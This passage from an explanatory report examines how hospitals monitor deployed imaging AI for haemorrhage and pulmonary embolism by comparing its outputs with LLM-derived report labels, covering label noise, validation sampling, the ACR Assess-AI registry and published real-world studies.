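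Using the rules first and an LLM only where they failed gave the best result, 0.99. The test somewhat favored this method, because the reference labels came from the rules wherever their output fitted the template. The advantage is probably small, as the team audited 400 of those entries and found no errors in the rules' labels. The rules failed on only 1.9% of entries, so a hospital with good templates may need an LLM for very little of its text.

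### Why a rare finding is the hard case

When a finding is rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can make a large share of the positive labels wrong. If 200 of 10,000 reports (2%) describe a haemorrhage, a labeller that catches all 200 and has a specificity of 99% will also label 98 of the other 9,800 reports as positive. About a third of its 298 positive labels will be wrong.

Suppose the haemorrhage detector has a true sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 180 of the 200 real haemorrhages. If its errors are unrelated to the labeller's, it also flags about 5 of the 98 scans with false labels. The hospital counts 185 detections among 298 scans labelled as haemorrhages and calculates a sensitivity of 62%. The detector correctly did not flag the other 93 falsely labelled scans, but the hospital counts each of them as a miss.

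Small differences in the labeller's specificity have a large effect:

| Labeller's specificity | False positive labels | Share of positive labels that are wrong | Detector's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 5% | 86% |
| 99.5% | 49 | 20% | 73% |
| 99% | 98 | 33% | 62% |
| 98% | 196 | 49% | 48% |

The detector's positive predictive value hardly changes, from 27% with perfect labels to 28% with a labeller specificity of 99%, because the false labels mostly fall on scans the detector did not flag. If sensitivity for a rare finding appears to fall while positive predictive value stays steady, that is therefore a reason to check the labels first.

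Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, explored the problem in simulations that the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* later published. In one of them, the imaging AI was perfect and 10% of patients had the disease. A labeller with perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 90% brought the AI's apparent sensitivity down to about 53%. (The preprint's abstract gives the labeller's specificity as 95%, but that would result in an apparent sensitivity of about 69%.)

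The pattern reverses for very common findings. If 90% of patients have the disease, the findings the labeller misses lower the AI's apparent specificity. Chavoshi and colleagues therefore recommend that prompts for rare findings favour specificity.

The simulations assume that the labeller and the AI make unrelated errors. In practice, both may make mistakes on the same patients. After brain surgery, for instance, the scan may look abnormal and the report may mention an old bleed. If the labeller and the AI both wrongly return "haemorrhage", the hospital will count a correct detection and overestimate the AI's accuracy.

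Mansuri and colleagues' results show how much this could matter. They used GPT-4o labels to evaluate AI that looks for pulmonary embolisms on CTs done for other reasons. GPT-4o labelled 457 of 37,191 reports as positive, and the AI had flagged 336 of the 457 matching scans, a sensitivity of 73.5%. The sensitivity reported to the US Food and Drug Administration was 89.7%.

If GPT-4o had mislabelled one in 500 of the negative reports, about 73 of the 457 positive labels would be false. Assuming the AI flagged none of those scans, its true sensitivity would be nearly 88%, and most of the shortfall would disappear. The AI may really have missed those clots, but the team validated the labels on 250 reports, which is too few to rule out an error rate of one in 500.

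### What a local check has to sample

A hospital has to test a labeller on its own reports before relying on it, and a small random sample is a poor test. At 2% prevalence, 200 random reports would contain about four haemorrhages. Even if the labeller made no mistakes on the other 196, the upper 95% limit on its false-positive rate would be about 1.5%, by the rule of three (about 3/*n* for zero errors in *n* cases). To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 negative reports without an error. Labelling these by hand would take more than 77 hours at 93 seconds per report, the time Wihl and colleagues measured for labelling ten findings.

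Sampling by label takes much less staff time. In the example with 10,000 reports, staff could find all 98 false positives by reading the 298 reports that the labeller marked positive. This would take less than four hours at 43 seconds per report, the average for the radiologists in Fink and colleagues' study.

To find haemorrhages that the labeller missed, the hospital also has to check a sample of the reports labelled negative. It could read some at random, along with extra reports that contain words such as "bleed" and reports on scans that the AI flagged. It has to weight each group by its share of all reports. Otherwise, the difficult cases will make the labeller look worse than it is, as in the haemorrhage study by Flanders and colleagues.

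The mix of positive and negative reports in the test also matters. Mansuri and colleagues tested their labeller on 200 reports of CTs done specifically to look for embolism and found 100% sensitivity and 92% specificity. They also reported that 96% of the positive labels were right, which is only possible if about two thirds of the test reports were positive, compared with 10.7% in the full set.

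If the labeller's specificity had been 92%, roughly 2,000 of its 3,279 positive labels would have been false. The AI rarely raised false alarms, so it would have disagreed with most of those false labels, yet it agreed with 87% of all the positive labels. The labeller's specificity was therefore probably much higher than its test suggested, and the test included too few negative reports to show this.

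The sample should cover every hospital in the group, since report wording differs between them, and include enough patients over 80 to reveal the weakness that Santomartino and colleagues found. It should also include hedged reports, reports that compare the scan with earlier ones, and reports on patients who have had surgery. Staff should set aside the test reports before they tune the prompt. Mansuri and colleagues used 300 reports for tuning, froze the prompt and then tested it on the other 200.

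One human reader is not enough to check the labels. In Wihl and colleagues' study, careless mistakes led to disagreement on 2.7% of labels, which is higher than the error rate a hospital needs to detect for a rare finding. A second person should at least review every case where the first reader disagrees with the labeller.

Reports may omit stable or less important findings that are visible on the image (*When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, 2026). Rereading the report cannot recover these findings, and most labellers code them as absent.

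### When the labeller changes

Flanders and colleagues also calculated the haemorrhage detector's performance with four different labellers. The scans, reports and AI outputs were the same each time:

| Labeller | Detector's apparent sensitivity | Detector's apparent positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 51% | 59% |
| Vote of the three best LLMs | 53% | 62% |
| Vote of all nine LLMs | 50% | 71% |
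| Vote of the eight open LLMs | 46% | 74% |

If a hospital switched its labeller from GPT-4o to the eight open LLMs and changed nothing else, the detector's measured positive predictive value would rise by 15 percentage points and its measured sensitivity would fall by 5. Staff might look for a software update or a new scanner to explain the change.

Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (2026) tested two prompts on coronary angiography reports, differing only in the structure of the JSON template. Results from the LLM GPT-OSS were fairly stable, but those from Mistral were very sensitive to the change. Labels can vary even with the same prompt and model. When Wihl and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times at its default setting, all three answers matched for 97.6% of labels.

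A hospital can limit these problems by using a dated version of the LLM, as Fink and colleagues did, and by storing the version and the prompt with every label. When it has to change either, it can run the old and new labellers on the same few months of reports. The imaging AI's outputs are the same in both runs, so any difference in its apparent performance comes from the labeller. The hospital can then relabel older reports with the new labeller so that a graph of the AI's performance over time doesn't jump on the day of the switch.

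A new reporting template or a change in how radiologists phrase their findings can also shift the labels, even if the LLM and the prompt stay the same. Rerunning the old labeller would not reveal this, so the hospital needs to check a fresh sample by hand.

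## How are the AI output and the report matched?

To compare a report label with the AI output for the same examination, a hospital needs a linked record of what the AI returned, what the radiologist wrote and how the scanner took the images.

In November 2024, the American College of Radiology (ACR), the US professional body for radiologists, launched Assess-AI, a national registry for such records (ACR, 2024).

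### What the record has to contain

The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (2024) lists the data a hospital sends for each examination. Its running example is an invented product called Pneumothorax Triage.

| Item | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient identifier** | PID-123-ABC | A mistyped accession number joins two patients' data and nobody notices |
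| **Accession number** | AN123456 | A patient has two chest X-rays in one day and the AI output goes with the wrong report |
| **Study date** | 24 June 2024 | The hospital can't follow performance over time |
| **Named finding** | Presence of pneumothorax | "Positive" could refer to any disease |
| **Result** | Present | There is nothing to compare with the report |
| **Manufacturer and model** | Company B, Pneumothorax Triage | Results from two products merge into one |
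| **Software version** | 44.1.2.3 | Results from before and after an update merge into one |
| **Time of inference** (when the AI analysed the scan) | 10:55 on 24 June | It is unclear whether the radiologist could have seen the result |
| **Final report text** | Findings and impression | There is nothing to label, or to relabel when the LLM changes |
| **Scanner metadata** | Manufacturer, model, slice thickness | The hospital can't trace a problem to one machine |

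The specification also asks for the radiologist's identity, which helps when agreement changes because of the staff rota.

A missing software version can cause the most harm, because an update can change an AI's performance overnight while every other item stays the same. Suppose a detector finds 92% of pneumothoraces until the supplier updates it in mid-June, and 80% afterwards. If the version isn't recorded, the hospital would calculate a sensitivity of about 86% for June and 80% for July. This looks like a gradual decline, and staff might blame an ageing X-ray machine. Recording the version would show them that sensitivity dropped sharply on the day of the update.

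Under the specification, a hospital should record the version that was running when the AI analysed the scan. If it looks this up months later, it may record the current version instead. Even the correct version number may not show that settings have changed. Kelly and colleagues greatly reduced their mammography software's recall rates by raising its thresholds, and the registry's required fields don't include the threshold. A hospital should keep its own log of these settings.

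Scanner metadata helps explain a change in performance. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) gives the example of a scanner software upgrade that lowers agreement for one AI product. Filtering the results by scanner and software version would reveal the connection. The registry can also collect details such as slice thickness and the date of last calibration. However, the required fields link the AI output only to an examination, and a CT often includes both thick and thin slices, so the record may not show which set of images the AI analysed.

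The hospital also needs a row for each scan on which the AI found nothing. If a product sends a message only when it detects possible disease, a missing row could mean the scan looked normal, the software crashed or the scan never reached the software. A log of completed runs would separate these cases.

### One pneumothorax, from AI output to dashboard

Suppose Pneumothorax Triage finds a large pneumothorax on the right side of a chest X-ray. It sends the registry three rows with the same accession number:

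| Question | Answer sent | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| RDE421, presence | RDE421.0 | Present |
| RDE423, side | RDE423.1 | Right |
| RDE424, size | RDE424.2 | Large |

These codes are common data elements, each with a precise question and a fixed set of allowed answers. The ACR and the Radiological Society of North America publish them on the RadElement website. Software has to look up each code because guessing its meaning is risky. For example, RDE421.0 means "present", although the zero might suggest "absent".

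The registry also accepts plain words such as "Present", but words and numbers can be ambiguous. *Automated Integration of AI Results into Radiology Reports Using Common Data Elements* (Mehdiratta, Duda and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that measures the aorta, the body's main artery. A bare number could be in millimetres or centimetres and refer to the inner or outer diameter. If the report uses one definition and the AI another, their measurements will seem to conflict even when both are right.

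Before the data leave the hospital, a local program called ACR Connect replaces the patient, accession and physician identifiers with substitutes. Only the hospital can look up the originals. The substitutes have to be consistent, because the registry can't join an AI output to a report if an accession number such as AN123456 becomes a different number in each.

ACR Connect also removes identifying details that it detects in the report text. This is harder than replacing a number because a name can appear anywhere, such as in a note of which doctor the radiologist phoned. According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the study date is the only protected health information (the US legal term for identifiable patient data) that the registry requires. The hospital remains responsible for de-identification and can preview the data before sending them.

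The ACR then adds the report to a prompt and sends it to an LLM through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models from several companies. According to the FAQs, neither Amazon nor the LLM developers may use the reports. One example prompt, for haemorrhage, is "In the report above, does the radiologist report intracranial hemorrhage?" The LLM has to answer "positive" or "negative". An equivalent question about pneumothorax would give the report label for the X-ray. The ACR calls this label "surrogate ground truth" because an LLM inferred it and no radiologist annotated it.

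The example prompt has no "uncertain" option and no rule about old or treated disease, but the prompts in use may be more detailed. The ACR says it develops and tests its prompts rigorously.

When the AI output is positive, it is concordant with the report label if the LLM also answers "positive" and discordant if the LLM answers "negative". The simplest concordance rate is the share of examinations on which the AI output and the report label agree, but this rate can be high even for a useless product. If 2% of reports describe a pneumothorax, software that never flags one will agree with 98% of reports. A hospital therefore needs separate counts of cases where only the AI was positive and cases where only the report was.

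The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) describes the dashboard where hospitals see their results, which the ACR updates monthly. A green star marks a hospital's concordance rate for one AI product, a blue circle marks the national rate, and a grey line shows the national rate's 95% confidence interval. The registry also offers comparisons with similar hospitals, such as those in the same region or with the same trauma level.

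The grey line shows uncertainty about the national rate, not the normal variation between hospitals, so it is easy to misread. Suppose the national rate is 95%, based on 100,000 examinations. A simple confidence interval would run from about 94.9% to 95.1%. A hospital with 200 examinations and the same underlying rate could easily score between 92% and 98%, and would fall outside the national interval almost nine times in ten. A star outside the line is therefore weak evidence of a problem at a small hospital.

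When discordant cases increase, staff can download the list and use the local lookup table to find the original accession numbers. Coombs and colleagues describe the Forensics App, a program that runs inside the hospital and shows the images, the report and the AI output together. A reviewer decides why the report and the AI output disagreed and can send that conclusion to the registry. For the X-ray, the reviewer might find that the radiologist missed the pneumothorax, that the AI mistook a skin fold for one, or that the LLM misread the report.

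### Who takes part, and what it costs

An ACR announcement republished by The ICE Community in 2026 lists 12 uses that the registry supports, including haemorrhage, pulmonary embolism, pneumothorax, breast density and bone age. A yes-or-no comparison doesn't suit all of these. For bone age, somebody has to decide how many months' difference counts as disagreement.

The only participation figure from the ACR's chief executive, Dana Smetherman, appears in Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, an undated article from after the launch. It reports that four health systems were fully live and dozens more were signing contracts or getting set up. With so few systems live, the "national" benchmark would mostly reflect the scanners and patients of a handful of organisations.

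The fee ranges from $1,500 for an organisation with up to five radiologists and five imaging locations to $12,500 for one with more than 55 of each. Organisations new to the ACR's registries also pay a one-time $500 registration fee. ACR Connect is free to install, though the ACR charges for some of the services that use it. The fee doesn't cover the hospital's own staff time for connecting systems and reviewing cases.

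In 2026 the American College of Radiology (ACR) announced a *Journal of the American College of Radiology* (JACR) article on the registry's design. The announcement describes how the parts fit together but gives no concordance rates. Coombs and colleagues illustrate the benefits with hypothetical cases. Two of the three work for the ACR, and the third holds office in it. These accounts make a good case for the design, but they don't show how often the registry has caught a real fault. The ACR also plans to accredit facilities that use AI, starting with 10 pilot sites in early 2027 (*ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program*, Imaging Technology News, 2026).

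### The standards that carry the data

An AI product may return its result as a screenshot, such as a picture of the X-ray with "pneumothorax" printed on it. A radiologist can read this at a glance, but monitoring software would first have to recognise the words in the picture. A structured report in DICOM, the international standard for medical images, stores the same result as coded fields.

IHE's *AI Results* profile specifies how to store AI outputs in DICOM. It has separate formats for findings, measurements, locations and outlines, among others, and sets minimum requirements for how viewers display them. A viewer that supports these formats doesn't need new software for each AI product.

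Mehdiratta and colleagues used this profile at the University of Pennsylvania. Their AI measured the liver and spleen on CT scans and stored the values in DICOM structured reports, labelled with common data element codes. The hospital's existing commercial software then copied each value into the radiology report field with the same code. The AI analysed 3,920 scans between May 2023 and February 2024, so the approach works in routine care. To use these reports for monitoring, the hospital would have to mark which values came from the AI.

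Hospital systems usually send each other reports as HL7 version 2 messages, which are lines of text divided by vertical bars. These messages work with many existing systems, but most of their medical content is free text. FHIR, a newer standard from the same organisation, HL7, is designed for exchanging data over the web and has separate, linked records for the order, the scan, the report and individual findings.

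IHE's *Integrated Reporting Applications* connects programs while the radiologist is working. When the radiologist opens a report, the viewer can open the right scan, and an AI tool can send a measurement to the reporting system. A program in the "Watcher" role can receive these events, so a hospital could use it to record whether an AI output arrived before the radiologist closed the report. However, the Watcher would not receive results that an AI tool sent by another route.

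IHE's *Imaging Diagnostic Report* (2026) is a draft for writing the whole report in FHIR, with coded content that software can read. Such reports could eventually reduce the need for LLM labellers, but probably not soon, because the draft concentrates on conclusions and recommendations and leaves detailed coding of the findings to later work.

IHE's *Radiology (RAD) Domain* page lists the status of its profiles. IHE normally expects profiles at the trial implementation stage to be stable enough for production.

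| Standard | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| **DICOM** | In routine use |
| **HL7 version 2** | In routine use, especially for reports |
| **FHIR** | In use, but coded radiology reports are still developing |
| **Common data elements** | Published and in use, but not widely for AI outputs |
| **AI Results** | Trial implementation, with some clinical use |
| **Integrated Reporting Applications** | Trial implementation since 2023 |
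| **Imaging Diagnostic Report** | Experimental draft, not recommended for production |

The October 2024 version of the Assess-AI specification accepted AI outputs as spreadsheet files, HL7 version 2 messages or FHIR records, but did not yet support DICOM structured reports, so a hospital whose AI product followed the AI Results profile would have had to convert its outputs first. For report text, only spreadsheet files and HL7 version 2 messages worked.

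### Several findings, or several scans

Sending one row per answer works well for a single pneumothorax. But if a patient has a large one on the right and a small one on the left, the AI may send two rows for side and two for size. The registry's spreadsheet format has no column that connects "right" with "large". The AI Results profile includes tracking identifiers for individual lesions, which could keep each lesion's answers together.

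The opposite problem arises when one report covers several scans. After a car crash, a patient may have CTs of the head, neck and chest under three accession numbers, and the radiologist may dictate a single report. If the report lists only the head CT's number, the AI outputs for the neck and chest will have no match. Leaving them out would remove many badly injured patients from the statistics.

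Attaching the whole report to all three accession numbers creates another error, since a labeller could read "rib fracture" and count it as a miss by software that detects neck fractures. It is safer to give the report its own identifier, list every accession number it covers and ask the LLM about one body part at a time.

Missing matches can also be hard to see. The Assess-AI registry lists examinations that lack an AI output, a radiology report or scanner data. But it uses scanner data to assign each examination to a hospital, so an AI output with no matching radiology report or scanner data appears only in the view for the whole organisation. Staff who check only their own hospital's page will miss it.

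Timing causes gaps in the scanner data too. ACR Connect processes an examination once 10 minutes have passed without a new image. It ignores images that arrive later, so the record may lack details of a late series.

### Reports that change, and AI results that come late

A trainee may write a preliminary report that a senior radiologist later corrects. Assess-AI accepts only final reports, keeps the first one it receives and ignores duplicates. Keeping only one report avoids counting an examination twice, but it can also preserve a mistake in that report.

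Suppose a radiologist signs a report that says "no pneumothorax", notices the AI alert an hour later and adds a correction. If the registry keeps only the first version, the AI's correct alert will look like a false alarm. If it keeps only the corrected version, it will hide the initial disagreement. A hospital can keep both versions with their times, and use the first to measure initial agreement and the second as better evidence of what the scan showed.

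AI outputs also arrive at different points in the radiologist's work. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a chest CT for which one AI tool writes to the PACS, another posts a score in its own worklist, and a third requires a separate login. A radiologist could sign the report after seeing only one of the three results.

The date alone isn't enough to tell whether the AI result was available before the radiologist signed the report. If the radiologist signs at 11:02 and the AI finishes at 11:05, both events have the same date. The registry's spreadsheet example records only the date of inference. Its HL7 and FHIR examples include the time, but this is when the analysis began, not when the result reached the radiologist. The required report fields don't include the time of signing. A hospital should log when each AI output became visible, when the radiologist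 opened it and when the radiologist signed the report.

These times also help when the AI analyses the same scan twice, perhaps because staff rerun it after an update. The hospital should compare the report with the output that was available when the radiologist signed it, and store the rerun's output separately.

### The wrong place, or the wrong finding

The AI and the radiologist can find the same number of lesions without finding the same ones. Suppose the AI marks three nodules and the report describes three, but only two nodules appear in both. Matching the nodules one by one would reveal a false mark and a missed nodule, while comparing the counts would not.

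Matching takes a lot of work without coded locations. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* evaluated a commercial tool on 650 scans at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. The team copied the AI outputs from the PACS into a spreadsheet, and two people extracted the number and location of nodules from the reports. The AI gave the lobe of the lung, the image number and the size of each nodule. A hospital could automatically match nodules that are in the same lobe and differ in size by no more than, say, 2 millimetres, but a person would still need to check two similar nodules in one lobe. The spoken hyperlinks that Benjamin and colleagues proposed would make matching easier.

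A report may also describe something the AI wasn't built to detect. Pneumothorax Triage hasn't failed if it doesn't flag a broken rib. The same applies to finer distinctions, such as when software designed to detect blockages in large brain arteries misses one in a small artery.

The type of patient and scan also matters. The lung nodule study excluded scans with contrast dye. It also excluded patients under 21, because the tool wasn't approved for children. A hospital that runs such a tool on scans outside its approved use should keep those results separate. Coombs and colleagues recommend either blocking this use or testing it as a new use with its own monitoring.

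## What have hospitals found when they compared AI with their reports?

*Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest comparisons, covering 332,809 head CTs from 37 US radiology practices between December 2023 and May 2024. A haemorrhage detector from the company Aidoc flagged 13,569 of the scans (4.1%), and ChatGPT-4 Turbo extracted labels from the radiology reports. Radiologists then checked the images and reports for a random sample of 200 flagged cases.

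### What 200 alerts can show

The reviewers didn't see the AI output, according to *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection*, a summary of the study. The percentages that Carey, in *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*, gives for the 200 alerts correspond to these counts:

| Outcome | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The report described a haemorrhage and the LLM recognised it | 120 | 60% |
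| The report described a haemorrhage and the LLM missed it | 1 | 0.5% |
| The AI was right and the radiologist had missed the haemorrhage | 7 | 3.5% |
| The AI's alert was false | 72 | 36% |

The LLM labelled 199 of the 200 reports correctly. It read only the impression section, and the relevant description in the report it got wrong was in another section.

About 128 of the 200 alerts were correct, a positive predictive value of 64%. Comparing the alerts with the LLM's labels alone would have given 60%, so the reports were a good substitute for expert review in measuring false alarms. The summary mentions a radiologist who agreed with a wrong alert, which is inconsistent with the 100% specificity that Rohren and colleagues report for the radiologists, but one case hardly changes the result.

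The radiologists worked with the AI and still missed seven haemorrhages that it had flagged, most of them during night shifts in emergency departments. Their sensitivity was 93.6%, but this figure covers only the scans that the AI flagged.

The 200 cases also can't establish the software's sensitivity, because the reviewers checked none of the 319,240 unflagged scans. If 64% of all the alerts were correct, the software found about 8,700 haemorrhages. Its sensitivity would be 96% if one in 1,000 unflagged scans contained a haemorrhage, and 73% if one in 100 did. Its specificity would be about 98.5% in both cases, because scans without a haemorrhage far outnumber those with one.

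Rohren and colleagues also looked for causes of the false alarms. After adjustment for other factors, the odds that an alert was false were about seven times as high on Philips scanners as on GE scanners. For example, if 30% of alerts on GE scans were false, 75% of alerts on comparable Philips scans would be false. Image artefacts raised the odds nearly fourfold. Alerts were much more likely to be right when the scan showed midline shift, where swelling or a large bleed has pushed the brain to one side. These estimates are based on only about 72 false alarms, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the scanner effect is large enough to justify a hospital with Philips machines checking its own alerts.

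The sample is too small to show a trend over the six months. With about 33 alerts a month, each month's positive predictive value would be uncertain by about 16 percentage points in either direction. Using the LLM's labels for all 13,569 flagged scans would reduce this to about 2 points, which is the main advantage of automatic labelling.

### Below the figures used for clearance

To estimate sensitivity, a hospital also has to label the reports of scans that the AI did not flag. Dapamede, Khosravi and colleagues, in *Beyond FDA Clearance*, did this at Emory University for two commercial products, one for pulmonary embolism and one for haemorrhage. Emory had installed both in 2023, according to AuntMinnie's *CMIMI* (2024). The team used Llama 3 to label the reports of 8,966 CTs for embolism and 14,637 head CTs from April to October of that year. It compared the results with those in the documents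 on which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had based its clearance (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

| | Measured at Emory | Clearance documents |
|---|---|---|
| **Embolism, sensitivity** | 80.3% (77.8–83.0) | 93.0% (90.2–95.1) |
| **Embolism, specificity** | 98.0% (97.7–98.3) | 93.7% (92.7–94.6) |
| **Haemorrhage, sensitivity** | 92.2% (91.2–93.2) | 93.6% (86.6–97.6) |
| **Haemorrhage, specificity** | 90.3% (89.8–90.8) | 92.3% (85.4–96.6) |

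The haemorrhage detector performed about as well as expected. The embolism software missed far more clots than expected from its clearance figures, but raised fewer false alarms. A higher threshold for flagging scans would produce this pattern, so the software may not have become worse at telling clots from normal arteries.

Labelling errors may also explain some of the shortfall. Llama 3 made no errors labelling embolism in an earlier test, but that test used only 500 reports for both conditions together, too few to rule out a 1% false-positive rate for embolism. If about a tenth of the 8,966 reports were positive, as is typical for these scans, a 1% false-positive rate would falsely label about 80 reports as positive. If the AI flagged none of those scans, its true sensitivity would be 88%.

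Both products had their lowest sensitivity in outpatients, at 77.5% for embolism and 87.4% for haemorrhage. Dapamede and colleagues found this notable because outpatients might benefit most from the software. But the confidence intervals are wide (58.8% to 85.0% for embolism), so the lower sensitivity may be due to chance.

Emory's later results for haemorrhage were quite different. Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, analysed 48,208 head CTs from one year and found a sensitivity of 81.5% and specificity of 97.4%. They quote the same clearance figures as the earlier study, so the product was probably the same.

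Sensitivity fell by nearly 11 points, but the team had changed its method. It replaced Llama 3 with GPT-4o as the labeller and left out uncertain cases and haemorrhages after surgery. The two results therefore can't show whether the software itself changed.

The later study shows more about which haemorrhages the software missed. The software found 95.9% of those larger than 10 millimetres and 75.2% of the small ones. It found 86.8% of acute haemorrhages but only 66.8% of chronic ones, which are usually less urgent. A hospital with many elderly patients, in whom chronic haemorrhages are common, could therefore measure a lower sensitivity than a trauma centre using the same software.

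Flanders and colleagues measured by far the lowest sensitivity for haemorrhage, between 46% and 53% depending on the labeller. Their hospitals used a detector from Viz.ai, and radiologists could see its results while dictating. It seems unlikely that the software missed half of all haemorrhages, because their LLMs often mistook scalp haematomas for bleeding inside the skull. If the labels behind the 53% figure were wrongly positive for 2% of the reports without a haemorrhage, and the detector flagged none of those scans, its true sensitivity would be nearly 80%.

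### How high agreement can hide missed clots

Several studies of embolism software lead with the share of scans on which the AI and the report agreed. Maehara, Guyant and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring AI Performance After Deployment*, used Llama 3.1 to label the reports of 23,319 CTs from July to November 2024. The embolism software flagged 368 of the CTs and agreed with the report on 98.8% of all the scans.

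That leaves 281 disagreements, which is many compared with the 368 alerts. The positive predictive value was 84.9% on scans done to look for embolism and 50% on scans done for other reasons, so between 56 and 184 of the alerts were false. The remaining 97 to 225 disagreements must be reports of a clot that the AI had not flagged. The AI's apparent sensitivity was therefore between 58% and 65%. Software that never flagged anything would have agreed with at least 97.7% of the reports.

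Aidoc summarises a similar study of its own embolism detector, covering 11,999 CTs done to look for clots between April 2023 and June 2024. An LLM labelled the reports, and radiologists reviewed the 373 scans (3.1%) on which the label and the AI output differed. Only the AI was positive in 111 of these, so only the report was positive in the other 262. There were 1,285 scans with an embolism. If that count comes from the LLM's labels, the AI found 1,023 of them (80%).

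The most original part of the study is an alert system to catch missed embolisms in individual patients. The system raised an alert when the AI had flagged a scan but the report was negative and the radiologist had not engaged with the AI result. There were 29 alerts, and four of the patients had an embolism. Finding four more embolisms in nearly 12,000 scans is a small gain, but reviewing 29 scans is also very little work.

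The study also tested whether the system could detect drift. A fall of 2–3% in specificity doubled or tripled the number of discrepancies, and the system could detect this within about three weeks. Falls in sensitivity would be much harder to notice because only about one scan in nine showed an embolism. A drop of three points in sensitivity would add about 39 discrepancies over the whole study, an increase of a tenth.

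Iversen (2026) reports in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* that Aidoc's software agreed with radiologists on 97.8% of 32,501 CTs over 18 months at Northwell Health in New York. Agreement was 98.18% for negative scans and 93.75% for positive ones, but Iversen doesn't specify whether "positive" refers to the AI's result or the radiologist's. If it refers to the radiologist's, the AI's apparent sensitivity was 94%. If it refers to the AI's, 93.75% is the positive predictive value, and the same totals imply a sensitivity of about 83%.

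Northwell's chest specialists reviewed the disagreements and sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of them, according to the trade magazine Respiratory Therapy. The AI was right in the other 11.3%, or about 80 of the 32,501 scans. Comparing the AI with the report alone would have counted those correct outputs as errors.

### Scans that the AI never analysed

Most of these studies start from scans that the AI had processed. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from every eligible scan at a large hospital in Dublin, which had introduced Aidoc's embolism software in February 2023. The researchers looked for incidental clots, which show up on a scan done for another reason, such as cancer staging. They searched the reports for words such as "embolus" and "filling defect", rather than using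 an LLM, and read every report they found.

Between September and December 2023, the AI analysed only 4,344 of 5,523 eligible scans. Coverage was about 90% for ordinary chest CTs but below 40% for CTs of the heart's arteries and for scans of the arteries of the upper chest and neck. A local fault in routing scans and selecting images caused the low coverage for those two types. The hospital corrected it near the end of the study after contacting the supplier. The team could not establish why the AI had skipped scans of other types.

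The reports described 32 incidental clots on the scans that the AI analysed. The AI found 21 of them, a sensitivity of 65.6%, but with so few clots the true figure could be from about 48% to 80%. The team also counted as misses three clots on scans the AI never analysed. This lowers the sensitivity to 60%, which better reflects what patients received. The AI raised only six false alarms, mostly because of artefacts.

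The software had also changed the reports. A trainee reviewed each scan as soon as the software flagged it, and the final report served as the reference standard. Radiologists reported incidental clots on 0.63% of scans, up from 0.35% in the same months of 2022. Nearly all the increase was in the segmental arteries, the medium-sized branches where clots are easy to overlook. Without the alerts, radiologists would probably have missed some of the 21 clots, and the AI would have appeared less sensitive and more prone to false alarms.

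### When the radiologists change

Changes in how radiologists respond to the AI can also look like changes in the software. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed an embolism detector at a large US academic health system for five years after it was introduced in 2019. The researchers used language software to extract diagnoses from the reports and compared them with the AI's results. Of the 62,915 scans done after each site had installed the AI, the AI and the radiologist both found an embolism in 8.9%, only the AI did in 1.7% and only the radiologist did in 1.6%. Measured against the reports, the AI's sensitivity was therefore about 85%.

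Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year but only 12% to 13% by the second, a change these averages do not show. A monitoring dashboard would have shown the software's positive predictive value rising from 70% to nearly 88%. Yet Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe its core functions as consistent throughout, although the interface improved.

They suggest that radiologists may have learned when to trust the AI, or may have started deferring to it. Fear of liability for a missed clot could also have contributed. If radiologists had merely begun to accept false alarms, they should have diagnosed about two more embolisms per 100 scans. The diagnosis rate did not visibly change during or after the rollout, which is mild evidence that deference isn't the whole explanation. But the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, which could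 have masked an increase.

Radiologists also differed widely in how often they rejected the AI's positive results. In the fifth year, the typical radiologist rejected almost none, while the 5% with the highest rejection rates rejected about half or more. It is unclear how closely they looked at the AI's evidence. The typical radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's key image for only 32% of alerts, and nearly all the alerts arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan.

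### How the results compare

The sensitivities and positive predictive values in this table treat the report as correct. Some are calculated from the published counts.

| Study | Scans | Source of report labels | AI's apparent sensitivity | AI's apparent positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rohren and colleagues | 332,809 head CTs | ChatGPT-4 Turbo | Unknown | 60% |
| Dapamede and colleagues | 14,637 head CTs | Llama 3 | 92% | Not given |
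| Chavoshi and colleagues | 48,208 head CTs | GPT-4o | 82% | 69% |
| Flanders and colleagues | 29,766 head CTs | Nine LLMs in various combinations | 46–53% | 59–74% |
| Dapamede and colleagues | 8,966 CTs for embolism | Llama 3 | 80% | Not given |
| Aidoc | 11,999 CTs for embolism | An LLM | 80% | 90% |
| Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues | 62,915 CTs for embolism | Language software | 85% | 84% |
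| Northwell, from Iversen | 32,501 CTs for embolism | Not given | 83% or 94% | 94% or 83% |
| Maehara and colleagues | 23,319 CTs, for embolism or other reasons | Llama 3.1 | 58–65% | 85% on scans for embolism, 50% on others |
| O’Herlihy and colleagues | 4,344 CTs for other reasons | Keyword search and manual reading | 66% | 78% |

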